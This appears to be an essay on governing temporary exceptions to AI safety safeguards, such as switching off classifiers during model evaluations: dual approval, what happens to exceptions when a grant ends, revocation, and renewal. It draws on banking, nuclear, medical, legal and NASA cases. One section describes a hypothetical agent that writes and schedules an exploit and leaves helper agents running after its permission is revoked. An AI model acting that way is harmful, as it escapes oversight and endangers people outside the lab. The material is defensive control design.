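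According to the trial court's opinion of February 2021, the bank's software could handle the interest payment only by processing it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account. The person who entered the payment filled in only one, and the two people who reviewed the entry also believed that one was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount and would have made sense for a correct payment too.

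Some lenders kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they were entitled to it. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court vacated that ruling on 8 September 2022. The appeal concerned who should have the money, so its outcome doesn't show that the approval process was sound.

If three reviewers each missed 10% of errors independently, all three would miss only one error in a thousand. In this case, the reviewers shared a false belief about the software, so a third review based on the same screen added very little protection. The failure shows why the number of approvers is a poor measure of safety. It doesn't show that three-person approval usually fails, since nobody hears about the wrong payments it stops.

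Engineers call this kind of failure *common-mode*, meaning that one cause defeats several safeguards together. Sagan (2004) describes it as one of three ways safeguards can backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on whether more guards would make American nuclear sites safer. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose several hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, where an accident destroyed them.

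Both approvals can fail together if they rely on the same false information. The committee may approve a grant, and the head may approve a test, because the infrastructure team has described the sandbox as having no internet access. Anthropic's incidents of July 2026 began with a false belief of this kind about an outside evaluator's environment. The engineer should therefore try to open an outside connection from the sandbox on each day of testing, and the head should see the result. At Citibank, an approver who had asked how many dollars were about to leave the bank might have caught the mistake without understanding the software.

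### A subordinate who cannot refuse

The head of evaluations ranks below the committee, which has already approved the class by the time a request arrives. The head might therefore read the grant as an instruction to let the tests go ahead. Zhao and colleagues note a similar difficulty in hospitals, where junior nurses may hesitate to question a drug that a senior colleague has prepared.

The order of the approvals makes this problem smaller than it looks. The request usually comes from the evaluation team, so the head is refusing their own staff, not the committee. Refusing is harder when a committee member or the chief executive wants the test. A company can guard against this by barring anyone who voted for a grant from making requests under it or lobbying for them. The committee should also have no power to overrule a refusal. It could ask for a new head, but it would have to do so openly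 and issue a new grant.

People may try harder when they expect their efforts to matter. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) describes guards at some American nuclear plants who felt so outgunned that they would probably run from an attack. Bunn expects they would be much more willing to stay if they had enough colleagues and weapons to win. An approver who expects to be overruled is in a somewhat similar position and has little reason to read a request closely. The comparison is only suggestive, but it supports giving the head's refusals real force.

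If a committee finds no refusals in the head's record, that is only limited evidence that the head approves requests too readily. If 5% of requests deserve refusal, even a perfect head would have nothing to refuse in about 21% of batches of 30. Planted requests would be more informative. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Similarly, a company's security team could occasionally submit a request with a serious flaw, such as an isolation report for the wrong server. The software would record the head's answer and block the exception either way. If the head approved four out of ten such requests, the committee would know that it had a problem, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

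### Responsibility shared between two people

With two approvers, each may leave the hard work to the other. Sagan calls this *shirking* and considers it a second way extra guards can backfire. Norman suspects it played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and he guesses that a smaller group might have caught the fault.

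Sagan's own figures give a more favourable picture of a second approver. As Bunn sets out the model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each guard added reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If their failures are otherwise independent, the calculation runs as follows:

| Guards | Effectiveness of each | Effectiveness together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
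| 3 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Two guards do best even under this pessimistic assumption. A second guard would add nothing only if each guard lost a third of its original effectiveness, falling to 50%.

The collapse at six guards comes from subtracting a fixed amount each time. Bunn shows that if each guard's effectiveness is instead multiplied by 0.85, the total rises well above Sagan's peak, to about 92% with five guards, and then slowly declines. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100%. No public data showed which curve was right, so the model can't be used to determine how many approvers a company needs, but it does suggest there is more reason to be wary of a fourth approver than of a second.

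In the two-key design, shirking should be easier to detect than among guards with identical duties, because the two authorities answer different questions. Suppose M-2 reaches the internet on day 34. The committee is at fault if the grant never required isolation, and the head is at fault if the grant required it but the head approved the test without a valid isolation report. But splitting the questions can leave gaps. The committee might assume the head will judge whether the test outputs are dangerous to store, while the head assumes the committee dealt with this on day 0. The grant should list which points the committee has settled and which it leaves to the head.

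Sagan's third concern is *overcompensation*, or taking more risks because a safeguard exists. Norman's example is drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. A committee might draft loosely because it expects the head to catch anything bad, and the head might approve quickly because the committee has thought about the risks. In the example with ten harmful requests, suppose the committee's scope now admits five of them instead of two, and the head misses 40% instead of 20%. Two harmful requests will then pass within the scope, as many as when the head decided everything alone. Any that get through the separate review will add to that total.

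Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system to test Sagan's three ideas about how adding guards can backfire. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as guards were added. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and it modeled guards, who do not write each other's instructions the way the committee writes the head's. Still, they suggest that a company with limited time should first look for facts that both approvers get from the same source.

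### When approval becomes a habit

A person who approves the same thing every week may stop checking it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes nurses who had to provide two signatures for each medicine. The second check had become "performative at best". One nurse asked why anyone should repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose when "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

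The nurse has a point, since rechecking an unchanged prescription will seldom find anything. But someone could pick up the wrong vial on any day, and a check that concentrated on this would be harder to do without thinking. The head's form could likewise begin with the question "What has changed since the last exception?" A new tool for the model would need a decision, but if nothing has changed, the head can spend the time checking the state of the sandbox.

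The second approval is also less reliable when the approver has too many requests to review. Nurses skip or rush checks partly because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses followed the double-checking policy for between 52% and 97% of administrations. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to carry them out. Ten exceptions in 90 days, or one every nine days, should leave the head of evaluations enough time to think. If the same person became the invoking authority for 40 such grants, the load could reach 400 exceptions in 90 days, more than four a day, and the second key would soon be as perfunctory as the second signature on the ward. The committee's approval can also become perfunctory when it renews grants repeatedly.

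If the head has approved 40 nearly identical tests on the same model, found nothing to question and learned nothing from the reports, the company may be better off changing the rule for that narrow type of test and letting software enforce the conditions. The head would then have more time to carefully examine the first test of a new model, where the second approval is most likely to catch a problem.

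## What happens to issued exceptions when the grant ends

In the worked example, the head of evaluations issues a 14-day exception on day 85, so it is due to run past day 90, when the grant ends. The committee has to decide whether such an exception ends with the grant or continues. The choice matters most when a grant ends early, because nobody can plan for that date in advance.

### Three rules and their dates

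Suppose the head issues an exception on day s under a grant that ends on day G, and the exception itself ends on day e. Under every rule, the head must issue the exception on or before day G.

Under *strict cascade*, the exception ends on its own end date or the grant's, whichever comes first. Under *survival*, it runs its full term, as long as the head issued it while the grant was in force. Under *run-off*, it ends on its own end date or a fixed number of days, R, after the grant ends, whichever comes first. The table applies these rules to 14-day exceptions under a grant that ends on day 90.

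| Head issues the exception on | Own end date (e) | Strict cascade: min(e, G) | Survival: e | Five-day run-off: min(e, G + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 70 | Day 84 | Day 84 | Day 84 | Day 84 |
| Day 80 | Day 94 | Day 90 | Day 94 | Day 94 |
| Day 85 | Day 99 | Day 90 | Day 99 | Day 95 |
| Day 90 | Day 104 | Day 90 | Day 104 | Day 95 |

Strict cascade and survival are both special cases of run-off. If R is 0, no exception outlasts the grant, which is strict cascade. If R is at least 14 days, the longest any exception may last, every exception runs its full term, which is survival. The committee can therefore choose any number of days from 0 to 14.

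The formulas also apply when the committee revokes a grant early, with G as the day of revocation. If the committee revokes the grant on day 50, a 14-day exception starting on day 45 ends on day 50 under strict cascade, day 59 under survival and day 55 under the run-off.

If the head issues all ten exceptions on day 90, survival would allow 140 exception-days after the grant ends, a five-day run-off would allow 50, and strict cascade would allow none. A cap of two exceptions at a time would cut the first two totals to 28 and 10.

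### Which rule should be the default

When the grant's end date is known in advance, the rules are almost interchangeable. A committee that wants all classifiers back on by day 90 can use strict cascade. It can also use survival and forbid the head to issue exceptions after day 76, since a 14-day exception issued that day ends on day 90. Strict cascade is slightly more flexible because it allows short tests in the last two weeks.

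An early ending removes that choice. If issued exceptions survive the grant and the committee revokes it on day 50, a model could run without classifiers until day 64, against the committee's decision. The committee could revoke each running exception separately, but it would have to find them all first, probably in the middle of an incident.

Strict cascade should therefore apply to exceptions that suspend a safeguard unless the grant provides otherwise. If that turns out to be wrong, the usual result is an interrupted test. If exceptions survived by default, a safeguard could stay off without current approval from the committee, and the head could extend the committee's permission by up to two weeks just by issuing an exception late.

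But strict cascade can increase the total time without classifiers. A 14-day evaluation that starts on day 85 gets only five days before the grant ends. If the team can't save its partial results, it has to start again under a new grant and spends 19 days without classifiers instead of 14. To prevent this, the software can show the head on day 85 that only five days remain, so that the head can approve a shorter test or tell the team to wait. Revocation comes without this warning, but by then the committee has a reason to stop the testing.

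Stopping at once is harder to defend when half-finished work is dangerous. Suppose an engineer has an exception to the rule against altering the safety logs, so that they can move the logs to a new database, which takes two hours. If the permission ends halfway through, the logs may be unreadable, and the company would lose evidence it needs to check its other safeguards. Letting the engineer finish is probably safer, unless the committee revoked the permission because it suspects the engineer.

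Before issuing an exception, approvers should ask what would happen if the work stopped without warning. In the M-2 test, the software can halt the model and switch the classifiers back on without breaking anything. Monitoring, isolation and secure storage of the outputs must continue, but they need no exception because they add protection.

Where a run-off is necessary, it should last only as long as the work requires. The two-hour database move, for example, doesn't need five days. The permission should cover only the steps that bring the work to a safe stop, so the engineer may finish moving the logs but may not start on another database. Every condition of the original grant has to stay in force during the run-off. If the infrastructure engineer stops checking the sandbox when the grant ends on day 90, a test that continues until day 95 becomes riskier.

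### How the reason for the ending changes the answer

Using the same clause for every way a grant can end would be a mistake. A five-day run-off for issued exceptions makes sense when the grant expires on day 90, but the same clause would also keep exceptions valid for five days after a grant is ended because the sandbox is leaking.

Expiry is the mildest way for a grant to end, because nothing has gone wrong and the original reasons for the grant may still be sound. If a committee ever lets issued exceptions continue after a grant ends, doing so is least risky after expiry.

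When a grant is revoked for cause, every exception that shares the fault should end immediately. For example, if the committee learns on day 50 that the sandbox leaks, all exceptions that rely on the sandbox should end. If the cause concerns only one exception, such as an evaluator copying a model's exploits to a personal laptop, the head can revoke that exception and leave the grant in place. Either authority should be able to end an exception without the other's agreement, because ending one only restores a safeguard.

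When an assumption behind the grant fails, people may not find out until later. Suppose someone gives M-3 an unlisted debugger on day 40, which ends the grant, and nobody notices until day 47. If the head issued an exception on day 43, no grant covered it, even though the head and the team acted in good faith. The log should record the test run under that exception as unauthorised, but the people involved should not be treated as rule-breakers. The results can still be useful, since the lack of authorisation doesn't make the measurements of M-3 false.

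Sometimes the committee narrows a grant instead of ending it. If it removes M-3 on day 50 and keeps M-1 and M-2, the software can check each running exception against the new wording and end only those for M-3. But if the committee lowers the limit from ten exceptions to five after the head has issued six, the new wording doesn't make clear which one is surplus. The simplest reading is that the head may issue no more, and that running exceptions continue unless the committee names one to stop.

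A replacement grant should not automatically revive exceptions that ended with the old one. Suppose the old grant ends on day 90, stopping an exception with nine days left, and a new grant starts on day 92. The head judged that exception on the facts of day 85. The sandbox may have changed since, or the new grant may require something the old one didn't. The team therefore has to request a new exception, which counts against the new limit. OpenAI followed a similar principle in 2026 when it restarted paused work one workload at a time. The committee decides separately whether to renew the grant.

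If the new grant begins before the old one ends, a running test can move to it without a gap, but somebody has to decide to move it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a suitable procedure called *rebinding*. A running task may switch to another source of authority only if that source is current and sufficient without the old one. The system decides again whether to authorise the task, keeps the remaining work the same, and issues a single-use receipt. The design also numbers each period of authority and never reactivates an old number. A renewed grant would get a new number, so exceptions tied to the old one would remain invalid.

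### Certificates and the moment that counts

Designers of digital signatures have faced the same choice. A *certificate* is a file in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person or website. The authority's own certificate can expire before the ones it has issued.

Suppose an authority's certificate expires on 31 December 2026. In June 2026 the authority issues Ana a certificate that lasts until June 2027, and she uses it to sign a contract on 1 February 2027. Under the *shell model*, a signature passes only if every certificate in the chain is valid when someone checks the signature, so Ana's fails. Under the *chain model*, each certificate only needs to have been valid when its holder used it. The authority's certificate was valid when it issued Ana's, and Ana's was valid when she signed, so her signature passes. The shell model corresponds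 to strict cascade and the chain model to survival.

Browsers apply something close to the shell model to websites, where they must decide whether to trust a connection now. Germany adopted the chain model for legally binding electronic signatures, where people may need to rely on a document for decades. The shell model works poorly for such documents. If Ana had signed in November 2026, when both certificates were valid, someone who checked the contract under that model in February would still reject it. A hybrid model avoids this by requiring that all the certificates were valid at the moment of signing.

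The hybrid is the right model for test results. Strict cascade should apply to testing itself, so the team has to stop after day 90. But a result from day 80 remains authorised, and nobody should have to discard it.

Survival shares a weakness with the chain model because both rely on the date of issue. A thief who steals an authority's key can make a new certificate and backdate it to a time when the key was still good, so careful systems add a timestamp from an independent party. A head who wanted one more test on day 91 could likewise date the exception day 90. This would gain nothing under strict cascade, since the exception would have ended on day 90 anyway, but it would gain almost two weeks under survival. The software therefore has to record the date of issue, and the head must not be able to edit it.

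Certificates can also silently become valid again. When an authority renews its own certificate but keeps the same name and key, certificates it issued earlier will usually pass the check again, because the software matches the name and key rather than the particular certificate. This is convenient for websites, but in an exception register it would make an old exception valid again because the new grant had the same title.

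### Databases and the effect of revocation

In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976), Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade worked out what should happen when someone withdraws a permission that others have passed on. Their system let users share access to a table and choose whether recipients could share it further. For example, Ana might give access to Ben, who gives it to Carla, and Ana might later decide to withdraw Ben's access.

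Griffiths and Wade's answer was *recursive revocation*, in which the permissions after Ana revokes Ben's access should be as though she had never given it to him. Carla also loses her access, unless she has it from someone else or Ben had another source when he shared it with her. The database checks this by comparing times. Suppose Ana gives Ben access at 10:00, Ben passes it to Carla at 11:00, and Dev independently gives Ben access at 12:00. When Ana revokes, Ben keeps his access because of Dev, but Carla loses hers because Ben had only Ana's permission to pass on at 11:00. If Ben had shared it at 13:00, Carla would have kept it.

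Ronald Fagin showed in *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) that the original version could deny people access they should have had, because it kept too little information about repeated grants between the same two users. He corrected this by having the database record each grant separately. If two grants overlap, an exception register should likewise record which one the head relied on for each exception, so that the end of one grant doesn't stop a test allowed under the other.

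SQL, the standard language for databases, later let administrators choose how to handle dependent permissions. If an administrator revokes Ben's access with CASCADE, the database also removes any permissions that depend on it. With RESTRICT, the database refuses to revoke his access while dependent permissions exist. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, applies RESTRICT unless the administrator specifies CASCADE.

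RESTRICT protects against accidents, such as an administrator tidying up Ben's account without knowing that Carla's work depends on it. But it would be a bad rule for revoking a safety grant, since the team could block the revocation by keeping one exception open. Before the committee narrows a grant for a routine reason, a company's software can still list the running exceptions that would end. If the sandbox is leaking, the software should end the exceptions first and list them afterwards.

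Recursive revocation also treats everyone who loses a permission as if they should never have had it, even someone who has only changed jobs. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia proposed non-cascading revocation partly for this case in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997). If Ben moves to another department, he no longer needs the table, but the colleagues he gave access to may still need it.

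In the worked example, the grant ends if the head of evaluations leaves the post. The departure alone is no reason to doubt the tests already running, which the right person approved on the right facts. A short run-off would be reasonable here, as long as the substitute takes over the supervision and can stop a test. But if the head left because the company discovered that they had been approving requests unread, all of their exceptions should stop until somebody has read the requests.

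### Insurance policies that outlast the authority to sell them

In the Lloyd's of London insurance market, an insurer can authorise another firm, called a coverholder, to issue policies on its behalf. Their contract, a *binding authority*, sets the kinds of risk the coverholder may accept, the maximum sums and the period in which it may issue policies. The coverholder then decides whether to insure each customer. This closely resembles the structure of a grant and its exceptions, although the coverholder is exercising an ordinary business power, not departing from a rule.

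Suppose a binding authority covers the calendar year 2026, and on 1 December the coverholder insures a bakery for 12 months. The authority ends on 31 December, but the policy normally continues for another 11 months. If the bakery burns down in May 2027, the insurer has to deal with the claim. Insurers limit how long their exposure can continue after the authority ends by capping the length of each policy. The coverholder commonly must keep servicing the policies it has sold.

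It makes sense for the bakery's policy to outlast the coverholder's authority because the bakery has paid for a year's cover, had no say in the contract between insurer and coverholder, and might struggle to replace the policy quickly. The insurer, which bears the loss, accepted this arrangement when it signed that contract. Very little of this applies to an evaluation team. It has paid nothing for its exception and can apply for another, while any harm from a test may fall on strangers who never agreed to it.

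Outsiders who rely on an exception have a better claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, explains that at common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a principal who has presented the agent as authorised may remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. The paper cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case of 1879, in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still liable to a trader who didn't know about it.

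When the developer tells an outside laboratory that it may use M-2 without classifiers until day 99, it should therefore state in the same letter that the permission can end sooner. On revocation, the developer should notify the laboratory and cut off its access. The laboratory may have a claim for wasted work, in which case the developer should compensate it but still turn the classifiers back on.

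### Section 702 after the statute lapsed

A large-scale example of survival was still under way in late 2026. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress authorised the programme until a fixed date. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a *certification* with the procedures for choosing targets and handling data, which a special court could approve for up to a year. The agencies then chose targets and sent companies *directives* to hand over data.

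Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued because the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* keeps any order, authorisation or directive already issued in effect until its own expiry date. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on the programme.

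If those certifications last until 17 March 2027, they will have continued for 278 days after the statute expired. A strict cascade would have stopped the collection on 12 June, and a 90-day run-off on 10 September. The clause also preserved the agencies' power to pick their own targets, because a certification covers a class rather than an individual decision. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. In the worked example, the equivalent would be letting the head keep approving new tests for nine months after the grant ended.

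The clause is better on supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules still govern whatever survives, the court keeps its oversight power, and companies that obey a directive keep their protection from lawsuits. The 2008 Act also continues certain reporting duties until the Attorney General certifies that no more collection will take place under the lapsed provisions and that the required reports are complete. A company that lets any exception outlast the grant should copy this, and the committee should receive reports until the last exception has closed.

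McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared a legal challenge, during which companies might stop supplying data. Yahoo had already refused to comply with a directive in 2008, in a gap between an earlier statute and Section 702, and the court ruled that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to obey. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) nevertheless described the theory behind the current continuation as untested in court. The 2008 ruling is a strong precedent, but it interpreted a similar clause in the earlier statute, not the clause now in use.

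An engineer who receives an instruction on day 93 to keep the classifiers off could have the same doubt Yahoo had. They know the grant ended on day 90 but may not know about a run-off. The exception itself should show its final date and the clause that allows it to outlast the grant. If it doesn't, the engineer should switch the classifiers on.

The deadline may also have put less pressure on Congress because collection continued after the law expired. Before 12 June, members of both parties warned of serious consequences if the law expired. By mid-July, Roll Call found little urgency in Congress and thought the continuing collection was probably part of the reason. Other reasons included a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies and President Trump's demand that Congress pass an election bill along with the renewal. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore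 the programme through the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, described a push to renew it before the new Congress arrived, and resistance from members who wanted a warrant requirement first.

Whether a weaker deadline is bad depends on what people would do under the pressure of a strict one. The Brennan Center argued that supporters of the programme were using the fear of a sudden stop to get it renewed without reforms. On that view, letting the programme continue past the deadline gave Congress time to debate the substance. An evaluation team could use the same tactic by warning the committee that ten tests will collapse on day 90 unless it renews the grant that afternoon. Setting closing dates to suit the tests would be a better way to deal with this than letting exceptions outlast the grant by nine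 months.

The 2008 Act also has rules for other kinds of ending. Approvals under an executive order to target Americans overseas could continue until they expired or until 90 days after the Act became law, whichever came first. This run-off period suited a change to a new legal regime. To replace an authorisation made under the earlier statute that Section 702 replaced, officials had to apply for a new one at least 30 days before the old one expired, where practicable. The old one then stayed in effect until the court decided, even past its expiry date.

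That last rule prevents a gap caused only by the court's delay. However, it sets no final date, so a slow decision extends the old permission. A company that wants a similar extension for its safety exceptions should cap it at a few days.

### Why revoking an AI agent's permission does not stop its work

Ending an exception doesn't necessarily stop the work started under it. Suppose the committee revokes the grant on day 34, in the middle of the M-2 test, and the software switches the classifiers back on at 6 p.m. By then M-2, working as an agent, has written an exploit, scheduled it to run at midnight and handed two tasks to helper agents. The classifiers will check whatever M-2 writes next, but they won't affect the exploit, which is now a file that can run without further output from the model. The helpers may also carry on without classifiers if the software checked their permission only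 at the start.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this second problem, in which someone shuts down a supervising agent and its helpers keep running with nobody in charge. It recommends passing the stop signal down to the helpers and checking authority again at every sensitive action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may keep a copy of data it can no longer open, and that a retry may repeat an action when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked.

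Software can also let an exception survive the grant when the written rule is strict cascade. Many systems give an agent a *token*, a digital pass that lists what it may do and until when. As Ibrahim and Li point out, a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. If the head issues a token on day 85 with an end date of day 99, a service that checks only the token will accept it until day 99, even if the grant ends sooner. Setting the token to end on day 90, when the grant expires, solves this for expiry but not for a revocation on day 87. To handle revocation, the service has to look up the grant each time, or the tokens have to expire within minutes. If each token lasts ten minutes and the software renews it only while the grant is in force, the agent loses access to any service that checks the token within ten minutes of a revocation, even if the revocation message never arrives.

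*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for networks of agents in which strict cascade is a basic rule. A delegated permission may not outlast the one it came from unless it has independent authority. When a permission is revoked, the system marks everything further down the chain as invalid, stops new work and handles actions in progress according to the kind of effect they have. It also records how long the revocation message took to arrive and what the agents finished in the meantime. If the delay exceeds a preset limit, people take over and treat it as an incident. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly calls for revocation to stop pending automated work as well as cancel active credentials.

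Zhu and Wang examine how anyone could know that the work has stopped. The table draws on their comparison of the usual signs.

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms a request to cancel | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | Work in progress, or work it passed on, may still finish |
| The agent's program closes | That one program has stopped | Queued and scheduled jobs elsewhere can run |
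| The issuer revokes the agent's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens made from it may work, and so may jobs that services accepted earlier |
| One service reports no outstanding work | That service was clear at that moment | A message from another service may be on its way |

An operator can see several of these signs and still be wrong. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent has reserved something with an outside provider and put a message in a queue to complete the deal. The operator then gets confirmation that the reservation was cancelled, revokes the token and sees the program close. The message is already in the queue, so a remote worker can still complete the deal.

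Shutting down the remote worker would stop that, but the worker may also be doing legitimate work for someone else. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang summarise, removes one delegation but keeps a shared agent's access as long as another valid route supports it, much as Griffiths and Wade's database did. Zhu and Wang accept this principle but find it insufficient because it determines who may continue, not what happens to messages the agent has already sent.

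Their own method has two main steps. In the first, the *cut*, a central ledger retires the old authority, so nobody can issue or extend a permission under it, and freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit. In the second, each service puts up a *fence* and from then on rejects any action that relies on the retired authority. The services then account for everything they accepted before their fences went up, and a checker matches each message sent against one that a service accepted, rejected or let expire.

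The cut and the fences can't happen at the same moment. If the ledger makes the cut at 18:00:00 and a provider's fence takes effect at 18:00:03, the provider may accept an old request at 18:00:02. The method permits this but requires a signed record. So even a strict cascade has a short run-off, which a company can measure and reduce but probably never remove.

The checker returns one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause a protected action, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. When the evidence is insufficient, a timeout is never enough for the checker to return the first verdict. If a service offers no way to inspect its work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt, the checker can't return the first verdict for any system that depends on that service.

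Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, nobody can expand the retired authority after the cut, work with independent authority survives, and the system does not wrongly declare itself clear, even after a crash or a replayed message. The proof requires that the list of services is complete, every service's fence holds, and every permission passes through the central ledger. If an engineer gives an agent an unrecorded password, at least one of these assumptions fails, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent does with that password.

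The experiments are small. In a test suite with no outside providers, the software behaved as specified in all 17 cases. An already scheduled action went through in two runs that relied only on cancellation and in one run with a cut but no fences. It was blocked in two runs with both a cut and fences, in one with a restart, and in one where an outdated process tried to act. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 records and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified ones.

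The run with a cut and no fences is the most useful for an exception process, because it resembles what happens when a committee marks a grant as revoked in its register and assumes that the tests have stopped. The suite shows that scheduled actions can still run after a revocation and that fences can prevent this. It can't show how often this happens in commercial systems, or how many providers would agree to install a fence.

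The problem is much smaller in a sealed sandbox because the company controls everything inside. It can put up one fence by freezing the whole environment, including the midnight job and the helper agents, while monitoring continues from outside. Someone can then delete the job before the environment restarts. If M-2 had internet access, the company would have to ask every outside service M-2 had contacted to do the same, and some would never reply. The head's closing report should use Zhu and Wang's three verdicts, so that an exception whose effects nobody could trace stays open as an incident after its permission ends.

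## Renewal and review: how temporary exceptions become permanent

A grant can also continue past its end date with everyone's approval. On day 90 the committee may renew it for another 90 days, and do the same on days 180 and 270. After a year, the evaluation team would in effect have a standing exemption, although it would still be labeled temporary in every document in the file.

Automatic renewal is the simplest way for a temporary exception to become permanent. If the software extends the grant unless a committee member objects, the grant can continue past day 90 without anyone deciding to renew it. Back-to-back exceptions have the same effect at the lower level, when a 14-day exception ends on Friday and the head of evaluations issues an identical one on Monday.

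A company can hide a departure from a safety rule, without extending the exception, by changing how it counts or defines exceptions. Suppose the log shows 60 exception-days, and the team proposes to count only the hours when a model was running. If the tests ran for eight hours a day, the same tests now come to 20 exception-days. The company can also rewrite the rule to say that classifiers stay on "outside the evaluation environment". The tests then no longer count as exceptions, and the committee's conditions no longer apply unless someone copies them into the new rule.

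### A temporary limit that expired on time at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured risk in January 2012, while a temporary increase in a risk limit was in force. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank limited such positions partly by *value at risk* (VaR), which JPMorgan calculated as the estimated daily loss that it should exceed on only about one day in 20.

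In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed how the bank temporarily raised a risk limit. The Chief Investment Office (CIO) had a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In mid-January 2012 the CIO exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million, to end on 31 January. According to the request they approved, a new VaR model was on its way and would cut the CIO's figure by 44%.

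The bank adopted the new model at the end of the month, and the CIO's VaR fell from about $132 million to $66 million. The CIO went from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it without having to shrink its position, so the temporary limit could expire on schedule. If the bank had scaled the CIO's limit down in the same proportion, to $47.5 million, the CIO would still have been in breach.

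The new model was also wrong. JPMorgan's own task force found in January 2013 that one spreadsheet divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 9.5% (10 ÷ 105), but the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 ÷ 210). The error halved the estimated volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

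The bank had a respectable reason to want a new model. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and they had started work on a replacement in 2011, well before the breach. An accurate VaR figure might well not have stopped the traders. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012, across five measures, and the trading continued. But the timing was bad, because people who are over a limit have a strong reason to believe in a method that puts them under it.

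A grant should therefore fix the counting method along with the cap. If the company finds a better method on day 40, it can run both until day 90 and use the old one to judge whether the team is within its cap. The committee can then compare both figures when it sets the next cap in the new units.

### Six waivers before the Challenger launch

NASA renewed an exception one flight at a time before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that year, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. *Field joints* connected the sections of the booster, and another joint connected the nozzle. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, to keep hot gas from escaping.

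The exceptions began in 1983. NASA had accepted that the secondary ring in a field joint might not seal if the primary failed, so the joint did not meet NASA's requirement that such systems survive one failure. On 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next flight, an official at headquarters signed a waiver. Two other managers told investigators that NASA approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but the official denied this. Many people continued to treat the secondary ring as a working backup. In February 1985, a top-level review accepted damage to the rings partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had conceded in the waiver that the joint lacked it.

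In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. The primary ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches. The secondary ring had held but was also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a *launch constraint*, a formal block on flying until NASA had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. The constraint applied to every later flight, but Mulloy waived it for each of the next six.

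Mulloy both imposed and waived the constraint, so there was only one key. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, but according to the Commission, the senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers.

The constraint then dropped out of the records. On 10 December 1985 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, asked Marshall to close its open O-ring problems, although it was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked a Thiokol engineer why he had recommended this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed, apparently by mistake. Marshall's quality representative, who normally reminded each readiness review about open problems, did not do so this time.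 Challenger flew five days after the entry, and there is no record of a seventh waiver.

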